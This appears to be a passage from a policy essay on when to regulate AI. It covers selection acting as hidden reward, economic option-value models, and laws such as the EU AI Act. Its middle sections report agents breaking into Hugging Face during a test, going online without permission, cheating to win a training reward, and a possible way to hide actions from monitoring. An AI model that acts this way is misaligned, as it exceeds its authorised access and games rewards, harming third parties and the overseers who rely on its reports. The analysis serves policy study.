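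They simulated the process with a small language model and three kinds of planning puzzle, which involved restacking blocks, pushing boxes around a grid, and scheduling the work of robots on Mars. Each round had four steps:

1. The model attempted 1,000 puzzles of one kind.
2. A program checked the solutions and discarded the wrong ones.
3. The researchers added the correct solutions to those from earlier rounds, keeping only the best one for each puzzle.
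4. They fine-tuned the model on this collection and started again.

After five rounds the model solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as it had at first, and five times as many Mars puzzles. Most of the improvement came from training the model only on selected outputs. On the block puzzles, the average number of correct solutions rose from 52 to 154 with selection, but only to 79 when the researchers trained the model on everything it had written, even though the last round used 356 examples with selection and 4,017 without it.

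Corrêa and colleagues prove that this kind of selection is a form of reinforcement learning, in which training makes rewarded answers more likely. The training method they consider multiplies each answer's reward by the change in the weights that would make that answer more likely. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0, the wrong answers contribute nothing, and the correct ones push the weights in the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers would. If 100 answers out of 1,000 are correct, the average push over all 1,000 is a tenth as large as it would be over the correct answers alone, but its direction is the same. Discarding an answer therefore has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero, even if nobody intends it as a reward.

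A program can check whether the answer to a puzzle is correct, but people often keep an answer because they like it. Imagine that half of a model's answers are flattering and half are frank, and that people share 60 per cent of the flattering answers and 40 per cent of the frank ones. If the next model learns only from the shared answers and copies their mix, 60 per cent of its answers will be flattering. Repeating this gives 69 per cent, then 77, 84 and 88. Without anyone asking for a flattering model, a mild preference has made flattery the norm after five rounds.

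Real training would change a model more slowly, because shared answers are mixed with much other text and developers can train against flattery. The researchers also used a checker that was always right and tested the model on the same puzzles that supplied its training examples. The experiment shows how a hidden reward works, but not how strongly one affects commercial models. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward could work against safety training, and that a bias in the selection could build up over several generations.

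Something similar happens when a company chooses between whole models. OpenAI made many versions of GPT-4o and released the one that did best with users in an A/B test. Even if it had never trained on the thumbs-up data, it could still have picked the most flattering version this way.

### One fault repaired, another missed

In 2026 OpenAI had to deal with faults in agents it hadn't yet released. After a long-running model got round restrictions during internal use, OpenAI paused, repaired and restored it. When it replayed a small set of those situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model had no good reason to explore its user's other computing resources or to try to get into those of other employees, but it did both, though the attempt to get into the other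 employees' resources failed.

OpenAI reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it restored access. This is encouraging, but the period is short and OpenAI was evaluating its own safeguards. It had also begun adjusting them to interrupt people less often, which makes the model more pleasant to use but could let more faults through if OpenAI goes too far.

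The attack on Hugging Face was a much worse failure. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company while taking a test of their hacking ability. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code. The agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems. On 19 July, the day before OpenAI published its reassuring account of the long-running model, they were exploiting a weakness in those systems that eventually gave them control of part of OpenAI's cloud. The safeguards that worked for one model used inside the company hadn't protected it from agents in its tests.

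OpenAI had plenty of warning, and its staff noticed the fault but failed to act on it. The behaviour first appeared in May, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. One internal team saw agents going online without permission, and on 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff investigated and decided the test could continue. Reuters reported that OpenAI often ran several tests at once, which produced more data than employees could keep up with (carried by Business Standard as *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*).

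Hugging Face acted to contain the damage before OpenAI did. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the login details the agents had taken, Hugging Face had already done so.

Training may have encouraged the behaviour. OpenAI found that in one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe their surroundings for weaknesses when their tools didn't work, and some received a reward afterwards. One agent that was supposed to recreate a program gained access to the original, copied the answer and got the reward for success. This resembles the selection in Corrêa and colleagues' experiment, except that here a correct answer could come from cheating. Scoring based only on the result rewards an agent for ignoring a restriction that stands in its way.

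OpenAI published a 37-page report on the attack and asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine it too. Fortune (2026) reports that their analysis ran to 91 pages, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only events between 7 and 13 July. That period includes much of what led directly to the attack, but not the warnings in May and June.

Neither of these episodes is direct evidence of what developers learn from mass release, because one began in limited internal use and the other in testing. Millions of customers might have found other faults, but nobody should want to discover this one in millions of copies at once.

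### Pauses and repeated repairs

After the attack, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks. It made its research systems more secure and developed monitoring meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour. The Straits Times' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* reports that this monitoring requires an extra 20 per cent in computing power. The monitoring depends partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI's own research had found that a model can learn to hide its intentions there if it knows it is being monitored.

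These repairs weren't fully effective. On 20 September another research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and again paused the training of its most capable models, for 11 days. It then had teams of agents attack its own defences. They found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed, and one in a widely used data compression tool, whose developers have since released a safer version.

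When training resumed on 1 October, OpenAI gave its most advanced models stored copies of web pages instead of live access to the internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* quotes the company calling this the responsible approach, given the current state of alignment research and security. This fix is more reliable than another warning system because it doesn't require staff to interpret an alarm correctly. But it applies to training, and customers will presumably still want agents that can use the internet.

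The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that METR and Redwood had found several further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards in its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

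In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests. This is the clearest case of a company holding back a launch because of a fault, and OpenAI found the fault without deploying the model commercially.

### Safety promises under competition

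These pauses could mean that competition isn't eroding safety norms after all. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised not to release a model with "High" dangerous capability until it had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a "Critical" model, the promise also covered development. OpenAI slowed down when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, even though its investors wanted faster growth. Liu (2026) reports in *Slamming on the Brakes*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's quarterly operating loss had just risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

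But the delay was short. AFP reported that OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month after the company raised the alarm. OpenAI may have worked quickly on the safeguards or set an easy standard, and outsiders have little way to tell which. Under the framework, OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of its own safety advisers. Liu also mentions commentators who suspected that "pausing for safety" could become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. None had evidence that this had happened at OpenAI, but the suspicion will be hard to dispel while the company assesses its own decisions.

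Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A sensible argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But if three companies are level and all follow this rule, none of them stops. The case for a binding promise is strongest when competition is intense, which is when this rule is least likely to permit a pause.

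Yet a company can weaken its promise and still pause some work when something goes wrong, as Anthropic did later that year. In July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. In a post on 31 August it said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

Both companies stopped after incidents had become public and embarrassing, whereas a pledge is supposed to take effect before anyone gets hurt. OpenAI's pauses also applied to training and internal use, not to the products it was already selling. However, more than 1,000 technology workers signed a petition for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman said that OpenAI would act alone until the industry agreed on shared standards (quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*). Most likely, competition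 erodes promises made in advance, while a bad enough accident restores some caution for a time. A few months of evidence can't show how long that caution lasts.

### Faults that users dislike and faults that they like

Deployment is good at correcting faults that annoy users. OpenAI withdrew the absurd flattery within days because users ridiculed it, and doing so helped the company's reputation. Deployment also helps with misuse that a company can see in its own records, such as the adverts for dubious medicines, provided someone checks those records.

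Deployment is much worse at repairing faults that users enjoy. The A/B test correctly showed that people preferred HH, and OpenAI took that as a reason to release the model. A test on ten times as many people would probably have shown the same preference with more certainty. OpenAI learned about the harm from emails, a separate study of users' wellbeing and reports of people in crisis, while journalists and a lawsuit made it harder to ignore.

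Agents could have a similar problem. A customer who pays for a finished task will be pleased when the agent finishes it, and may never find out that the agent ignored a restriction along the way. If that customer's approval helps train the next model, that model will be even more likely to ignore restrictions. So far, the evidence that agents learn this way comes from OpenAI's training runs, not sales. A company can prevent it by checking how an agent did the work, not just whether it succeeded, but those checks cost money and will sometimes make the product look less capable than a competitor's.

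## How to weigh acting early against acting late

A government that wants companies to check how their agents work, and not just whether they succeed, must weigh a cost it can roughly estimate against a harm that may never happen. Companies might also find and fix faults without being told to. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, at first in decisions about wild land and pollution.

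### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher worked out the idea of option value for land development, which is often irreversible.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town is considering flooding a valley to make a reservoir. If it builds now, it will gain 1 over the next ten years. After that, it is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 6, which is an average gain of 2. Building now is worth 3 on average. If the town waits ten years and learns nothing, it will build then and gain only 2 on average, so building now is better.

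But if the town will know in ten years how the reservoir would turn out, it can wait and build only if the outcome would be good, so waiting is worth half of 10, or 5. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 2 to 5. The difference of 3 is the option value, which is the value of a 50 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 6.

Waiting can still be wrong. If the reservoir would bring in 4 over the first ten years, building now is worth 6 and beats waiting, even though the option value is still 3. Option value is never negative, but it is only one part of the net benefit of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) make this point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in response to an economist who had confused the two.

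Both sides of the argument over AI rules can use this idea. Firms that reorganise around a harmful design may be unable to go back, and a start-up that closes because it can't afford an audit won't reopen when the legislature drops the requirement.

In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) combines both kinds of irreversibility in one example. A government can spend $2 billion to end pollution that would otherwise do about $2.5 billion of damage. It now expects each ton to do $20 of damage, but in ten years it will learn whether the true figure is $10 or $30. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours acting now, for a gain of $500 million. But waiting is worth $87 million more, because there is an even chance that the damage will turn out to be $10 a ton, which is too low to justify the spending.

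The answer changes if the pollution lasts longer or the policy is easier to cancel. If the pollution clears half as fast, acting now is better by $162 million. If the government could recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by cancelling it, acting now is better by $98 million. So a government may have good reason to adopt a reversible rule earlier than a permanent one that does the same good. But partial reversibility may not be enough. In Pindyck's example, the government would cancel the policy only if it could recover more than 62.5 per cent of the cost, so a policy with half its cost recoverable might as well be permanent.

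Greater uncertainty doesn't necessarily favour acting early either. When Pindyck spreads the possible damage more widely, to $0 or $40 a ton, the advantage of waiting rises to $506 million. The government can still act in ten years if the damage turns out to be high, and it saves more if the damage turns out to be low. But this depends on the policy working just as well for new pollution in ten years. If a faulty AI system could do most of its damage before anyone responded, the bad outcome would count for much more in the decision.

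Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* starts from the finding that, in environmental policy, sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than the permanence of the damage. This counts against early rules, but whether it applies to AI depends on which rule a government chooses and what harm it is trying to prevent.

### A rule for deciding

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

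X = p[qK + (1 − q)H]

Here p is the chance that a design is harmful, and q is the chance that using it reveals the harm in time to correct it. K is the cost of correcting it late, H is the harm if nobody corrects it, and X is the expected loss from waiting. An early safeguard that costs C and prevents a share e of this loss is worth having when C is less than eX.

Suppose p is 0.2, H is 100, K is 30 and C is 8. If use is certain to reveal the harm, X is 0.2 × 30, or 6, which is less than C. If use has only an even chance of revealing it, the average loss from a harmful design is 65, so X is 0.2 × 65, or 13, which is more than C.

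| Chance that use reveals the harm in time (q) | Share of the loss prevented (e) | Expected loss prevented (eX) | Cost of the safeguard (C) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 8 | Act |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 8 | Wait |

With a perfect safeguard, acting early is better than waiting unless use has more than about an 86 per cent chance of revealing the harm in time. If that chance is 50 per cent, the safeguard has to prevent at least 62 per cent of the loss for acting early to be better.

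Invented numbers can't settle anything about AI, but the formula helps to show what two people disagree about:

- Whether the design is harmful (p). Critics point to designs that nobody has properly tried, and defenders to how useful people find chat assistants.
- Whether use reveals the harm (q). Users noticed GPT-4o's absurd flattery within days, but OpenAI took much longer to recognise the harm to people who enjoyed it.
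- What late correction costs (K). This is the argument about lock-in. The cost is low for an assistant's tone, and much higher for an agent that a bank has connected to all its records.
- How bad the uncorrected harm would be (H). It could be anything from wasted money to a disaster that nobody recovers from.
- What the safeguard costs (C). This includes good products that never appear, which are the hardest part to count.
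- How well the safeguard works (e). For the American cigarette warning of 1966, e may even have been negative, because the federal rules blocked stronger ones in some states.

The formula leaves out when people find a fault, which matters a great deal if correcting it costs 5 in the first year and 30 in the fifth. It also assumes that people act on the faults they find, so a fault they notice and ignore counts as one they never found. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw agents going online without permission weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and let the test continue.

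The formula also leaves out who bears C and H. A company may bear most of C while other people bear most of H, so a safeguard that is good for society can look like a waste of money to the company. If H is enormous, the answer depends almost entirely on guesses. With H at 1,000 instead of 100, a perfect safeguard is worth having unless the chance of timely discovery is about 99 per cent or higher. People can justify almost any rule by imagining a big enough catastrophe, but leaving catastrophes out amounts to assuming that they can't happen.

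Some safeguards are worth more than the formula implies, because they help people find faults. If a duty to report incidents raised q from 0.5 to 0.7, X would fall from 13 to 10.2. Reporting would then be worth up to 2.8 even if it prevented nothing directly.

A safeguard also has a lower expected cost if the government can drop it later. Suppose use is certain to show whether the design is harmful, and the government can recover half of C if it is harmless. The government then has an 80 per cent chance of getting 4 back, so the expected cost falls from 8 to 4.8. That is less than 6, so acting early is now better than waiting, even though use would have revealed any harm.

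### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to do more damage than good, and some of the sectors using it will then be unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman mention ChatGPT in secondary schools as an example of a use that might be hard to reverse.

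In their model, people learn about the danger by waiting. They start by giving disaster a 20 per cent chance, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster lowers their estimate, to about 8 per cent after 20 years and about 3 per cent after 40.

A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output is worth more than the risk of being trapped. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors using the technology would be trapped, and that the damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, then under their formula about 3 per cent of sectors would use it after 20 years, and nearly 80 per cent after 40.

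If the new technology grows 1.8 percentage points faster, full adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. The assumption is that a more capable technology also does more damage when it goes wrong, while a short delay gives up little compared with the enormous benefits still to come. When the possible damage is smaller than the benefits, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies will adopt AI too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first, since a social media company could profit from AI-generated disinformation that harms democracy. A tax that differs between sectors could correct both problems, but it might have to be huge. If a disaster would do damage worth four times a sector's output and companies would bear half of that damage, the right tax with the slower-growing technology starts at about 71 per cent of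 output and falls to about 30 per cent after 20 years without a disaster. These results depend heavily on the assumed initial 20 per cent risk of disaster, which Acemoglu and Lensman chose by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI.

Gans (2024) replies in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that people may learn about harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, if a quarter of the economy adopts AI in the first period and AI is harmful, there is a 25 per cent chance that people find out before the second.

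Suppose that using AI everywhere brings a benefit of 10 in each period, but there is a 30 per cent chance that AI is harmful and also does damage of 40 in each period. Adopting it everywhere loses 2 on average in the first period, because 30 per cent of 40 is 12, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, people stop using it; otherwise they gain another 10 in the second period. The 70 per cent chance of that gain adds 7, for a total of 5 (ignoring the small discount Gans applies to later benefits). So it can make sense to adopt AI everywhere despite an expected loss in the first period, in order to learn whether it is harmful.

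If people can't stop using AI once they have started, the same numbers lead to the opposite conclusion, that it is best never to start. With a 20 per cent chance of harm, it would be best to start by using AI in two-thirds of the economy.

Gans examines how being able to learn about harm changes the amount of AI people should adopt in the first period. He calls a planner optimistic if adopting AI looks worthwhile on present beliefs, and pessimistic if it doesn't.

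| How people learn | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Only by using AI | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; the same or faster if pessimistic |
| By studying it in a laboratory | No difference | Adopt more slowly if optimistic; no difference if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman's recommendation to go slowly belongs in the bottom right of the table. They accept that early adoption might help people learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

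Economists had a similar disagreement about wild land decades earlier. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that if only development can reveal its consequences, the case for some development is stronger. But they asked whether development really is the only way to find out, and how much of it would be needed. An oil company has to drill to learn whether there is enough oil off California, but a biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without cutting the forest down.

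How much use it takes to reveal a harm is particularly important for AI. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI, so a small trial is unlikely to reveal one. If a trial in 1 per cent of the economy were instead certain to reveal any harm, it would be worth about 6.9, given a 30 per cent chance of harm and no way for users to go back. That is more than adopting AI everywhere would be worth, even if users could reverse it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an article for a general audience, Gans recommends small experiments rather than a pause.

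Some harms of AI are easier to study in advance than others. Testers can find out whether a model is good at hacking before anyone buys it. Predicting how students' habits will change is much harder, because teachers will change their assignments and students will respond. Gans also uses education as an example, since AI may discourage students at first but later give them personal tuition. A government could reasonably slow the release of a model that is good at hacking while letting schools experiment with one that isn't. But testing has risks too, as Hugging Face discovered, and neither Gans nor Acemoglu and Lensman count harm in the laboratory.

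### When only the company learns

In both models, the government knows as much as anyone else. But a developer usually sees the faults in its AI systems first, and may have reasons not to disclose them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, consider a regulator that doesn't know what a company will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything. They assume that the company wants to go further than the regulator does, and that nobody can undo research. People who have learned to build bombs, for example, will always know how.

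In this analysis, under the rule that does best in the worst case, the company pays a fixed fee to begin and no extra tax as its research progresses, until it reaches a hard limit and has to stop. The limit could be on the computing power used in training or on how widely the company releases a product.

A tax on each further step could make a company stop when continuing would be better for everyone. Without the tax, a company stops early only when it has learned something discouraging, in which case the regulator would also want it to stop.

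The limit is meant for companies that are too willing to continue. Suppose the next step would gain 10 if the technology is safe and lose society 40 if it is harmful, but the company would bear only 20 of that loss. The company will continue as long as it thinks the chance of harm is below a third, whereas society would want it to stop once the chance reaches a fifth. A company that honestly puts the chance at 25 per cent will therefore continue when it shouldn't.

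Rare and extreme harms make this more dangerous, because a company that sees nothing go wrong for a while may stay just confident enough to keep going. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that under a steady tax without a hard limit, there is no bound on how badly this can end for the public. But a hard limit also stops companies with excellent evidence that their technology is safe, because the regulator can't tell that evidence from weak evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo would therefore let the regulator move the limit when its own beliefs change, but not just because the company has become more confident. This only works if the regulator employs people who can judge the evidence.

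The three models lead to different advice largely because they rest on different assumptions about learning. If people learn by waiting, they should usually go slowly. If they learn by using AI and can stop, they should go faster. If only the company learns, the regulator should let it experiment up to a limit. All three are mainly about how much AI to develop or use, so they are little help in choosing between designs.

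Gans argues that by the time a harm emerges, the leading architecture may have progressed so far that switching is difficult or impossible. He therefore wants governments to fund research on architectures that companies are neglecting, even while another dominates in use. His argument supports preserving alternatives more strongly than it supports slowing the leading design.

### What legislators have done

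The European Union's AI Act shows how an early law can miss the product that later matters most. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. Systems for hiring staff or running a power grid were "high risk" and had to meet strict requirements, while most chatbots only had to make clear that they were machines. The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, which people can adapt to any of these uses. OpenAI released ChatGPT while the law was still under negotiation, and the final version included a chapter on general-purpose models.

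The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply a year later. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, but the Commission can change that threshold without a new law.

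The rules for high-risk uses, which were in the original proposal, have taken longer. The first were due in August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The same law bans AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

So the EU began with the wrong categories, much as Ball would expect, but legislators were able to add to them. The postponement also suggests that early laws aren't as hard to loosen as their opponents fear. But people who expected protection in 2026 will have to wait, and some companies had already paid to comply.

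The Act also requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) traces these to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which set up the first in 2016. Firms could test new products under supervision, with temporary relief from some rules. Acemoglu and Lensman use the same word for something stricter, a ban on the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Koh and Sanguanmoo also compare their hard limit to a sandbox. An ordinary sandbox may not provide the protection in either model.

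American states began later and required less. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, has applied since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. These provisions are close to what Bommasani and colleagues recommended. The maximum fine per violation is $1 million. The strictest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so for them that fine is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue.

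New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. WXXI News reported in October 2026 that developers would have to register from November, but the law doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Ramzanali and Lenhart wrote on 2 December 2026 that Illinois would soon require leading developers to hire independent auditors, and that California would soon begin approving and overseeing organisations that check AI risks.

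These state laws mainly help people find faults, so they raise q more than e in the formula. They may also be short-lived, because Congress could override them, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have done. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the bill set such a demanding test for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power. A similar federal law would remove several sources of evidence and put little in their place.

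### Which rules are easiest to undo

Collingridge favoured decisions that are cheap to correct, and Pindyck's example shows why that can justify acting sooner. The main instruments differ a good deal in this respect:

| Instrument | How it helps | How easily a government can undo it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Helps outsiders find faults | Easily, though companies can't make published information secret again | Companies may publish a great deal and reveal little |
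| Incident reporting | Helps regulators find faults after release | Easily | Does little if nobody investigates the reports |
| Expiry dates | Limit the cost of a bad rule | The rule ends by itself | A good rule may end too |
| Portability of data and settings | Makes it cheaper for customers to leave a supplier | Fairly easily, but companies can't recover what they spent | May only move customers between suppliers of the same design |
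| Funding for other designs | Gives the industry something to switch to | In stages, though money already spent is gone | Most of the designs may fail |
| Licensing | Can stop a dangerous release | With difficulty, because it needs an agency and may drive firms out | May protect large companies from competition |

Some of these measures work better together. In the example where the expected loss from waiting is 13, raising q to 0.7 through incident reporting reduces the loss by 2.8. If the government instead funds an alternative design that cuts the cost of late correction from 30 to 10, the loss falls by 2. Doing both reduces it by 5.6, more than the 4.8 from adding the separate reductions, because an alternative is most useful when people find out in time that they need it.

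Funding alternatives isn't always wise, however. In a later paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans compares two competing lines of technology and finds a motive for putting more resources into the harmful one, which challenges the usual case for variety. He also finds that holding companies liable for harm often works better than restricting them beforehand. A government could limit its losses by paying for several small prototypes and increasing the funding only for those that do well, but the government would learn little about designs that work only at a very large scale.

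A portability rule could still help after a government repealed it, if companies kept using the common format. But to help people who want something other than a chat assistant, the rule would have to cover records and settings that quite different tools could use.

If a rule has an expiry date, its supporters must win another vote to keep it. Legislators can shift that burden to the rule's opponents by putting the expiry date on an exemption instead. The EU's postponement works roughly this way, because the high-risk rules will begin in 2027 and 2028 unless opponents persuade legislators to delay them again.

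Rules that are easy to reverse also have disadvantages. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary agency rules. The Commerce Department's brief restriction on Anthropic's models is an example of such regulation. When officials settle a restriction in private, outsiders can't easily tell whether the danger has passed or the company has bargained well. If a government can drop a rule quickly, it should therefore publish the conditions for dropping it.

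Licensing is the hardest of these instruments to undo, but only it can stop a company before it releases a dangerous model. Reporting incidents is little help if the first incident is a catastrophe. If there were no chance of use revealing the harm in time, the expected loss in the example would be 20, and a licence that prevented 70 per cent of it would be worth up to 14. A government could limit the damage to competition by requiring licences only for models with specific dangerous abilities, such as carrying out major cyberattacks, and not for ordinary chat assistants.

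The leaders of AI companies disagree about how far governance should go. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA in the summer of 2026, and Altman and Musk praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

A government can prepare for licensing without introducing it. It could enact a law that sets out how licences would work but applies only once models pass a particular test. In the meantime, it could hire people to run the tests. Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* for building this kind of capacity now, whether one is optimistic or pessimistic about AI. If dangerous abilities never appear, the government can give those people other work. Hiring and training them would be much harder in the months after a serious accident, when other governments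 would be looking for the same few experts.
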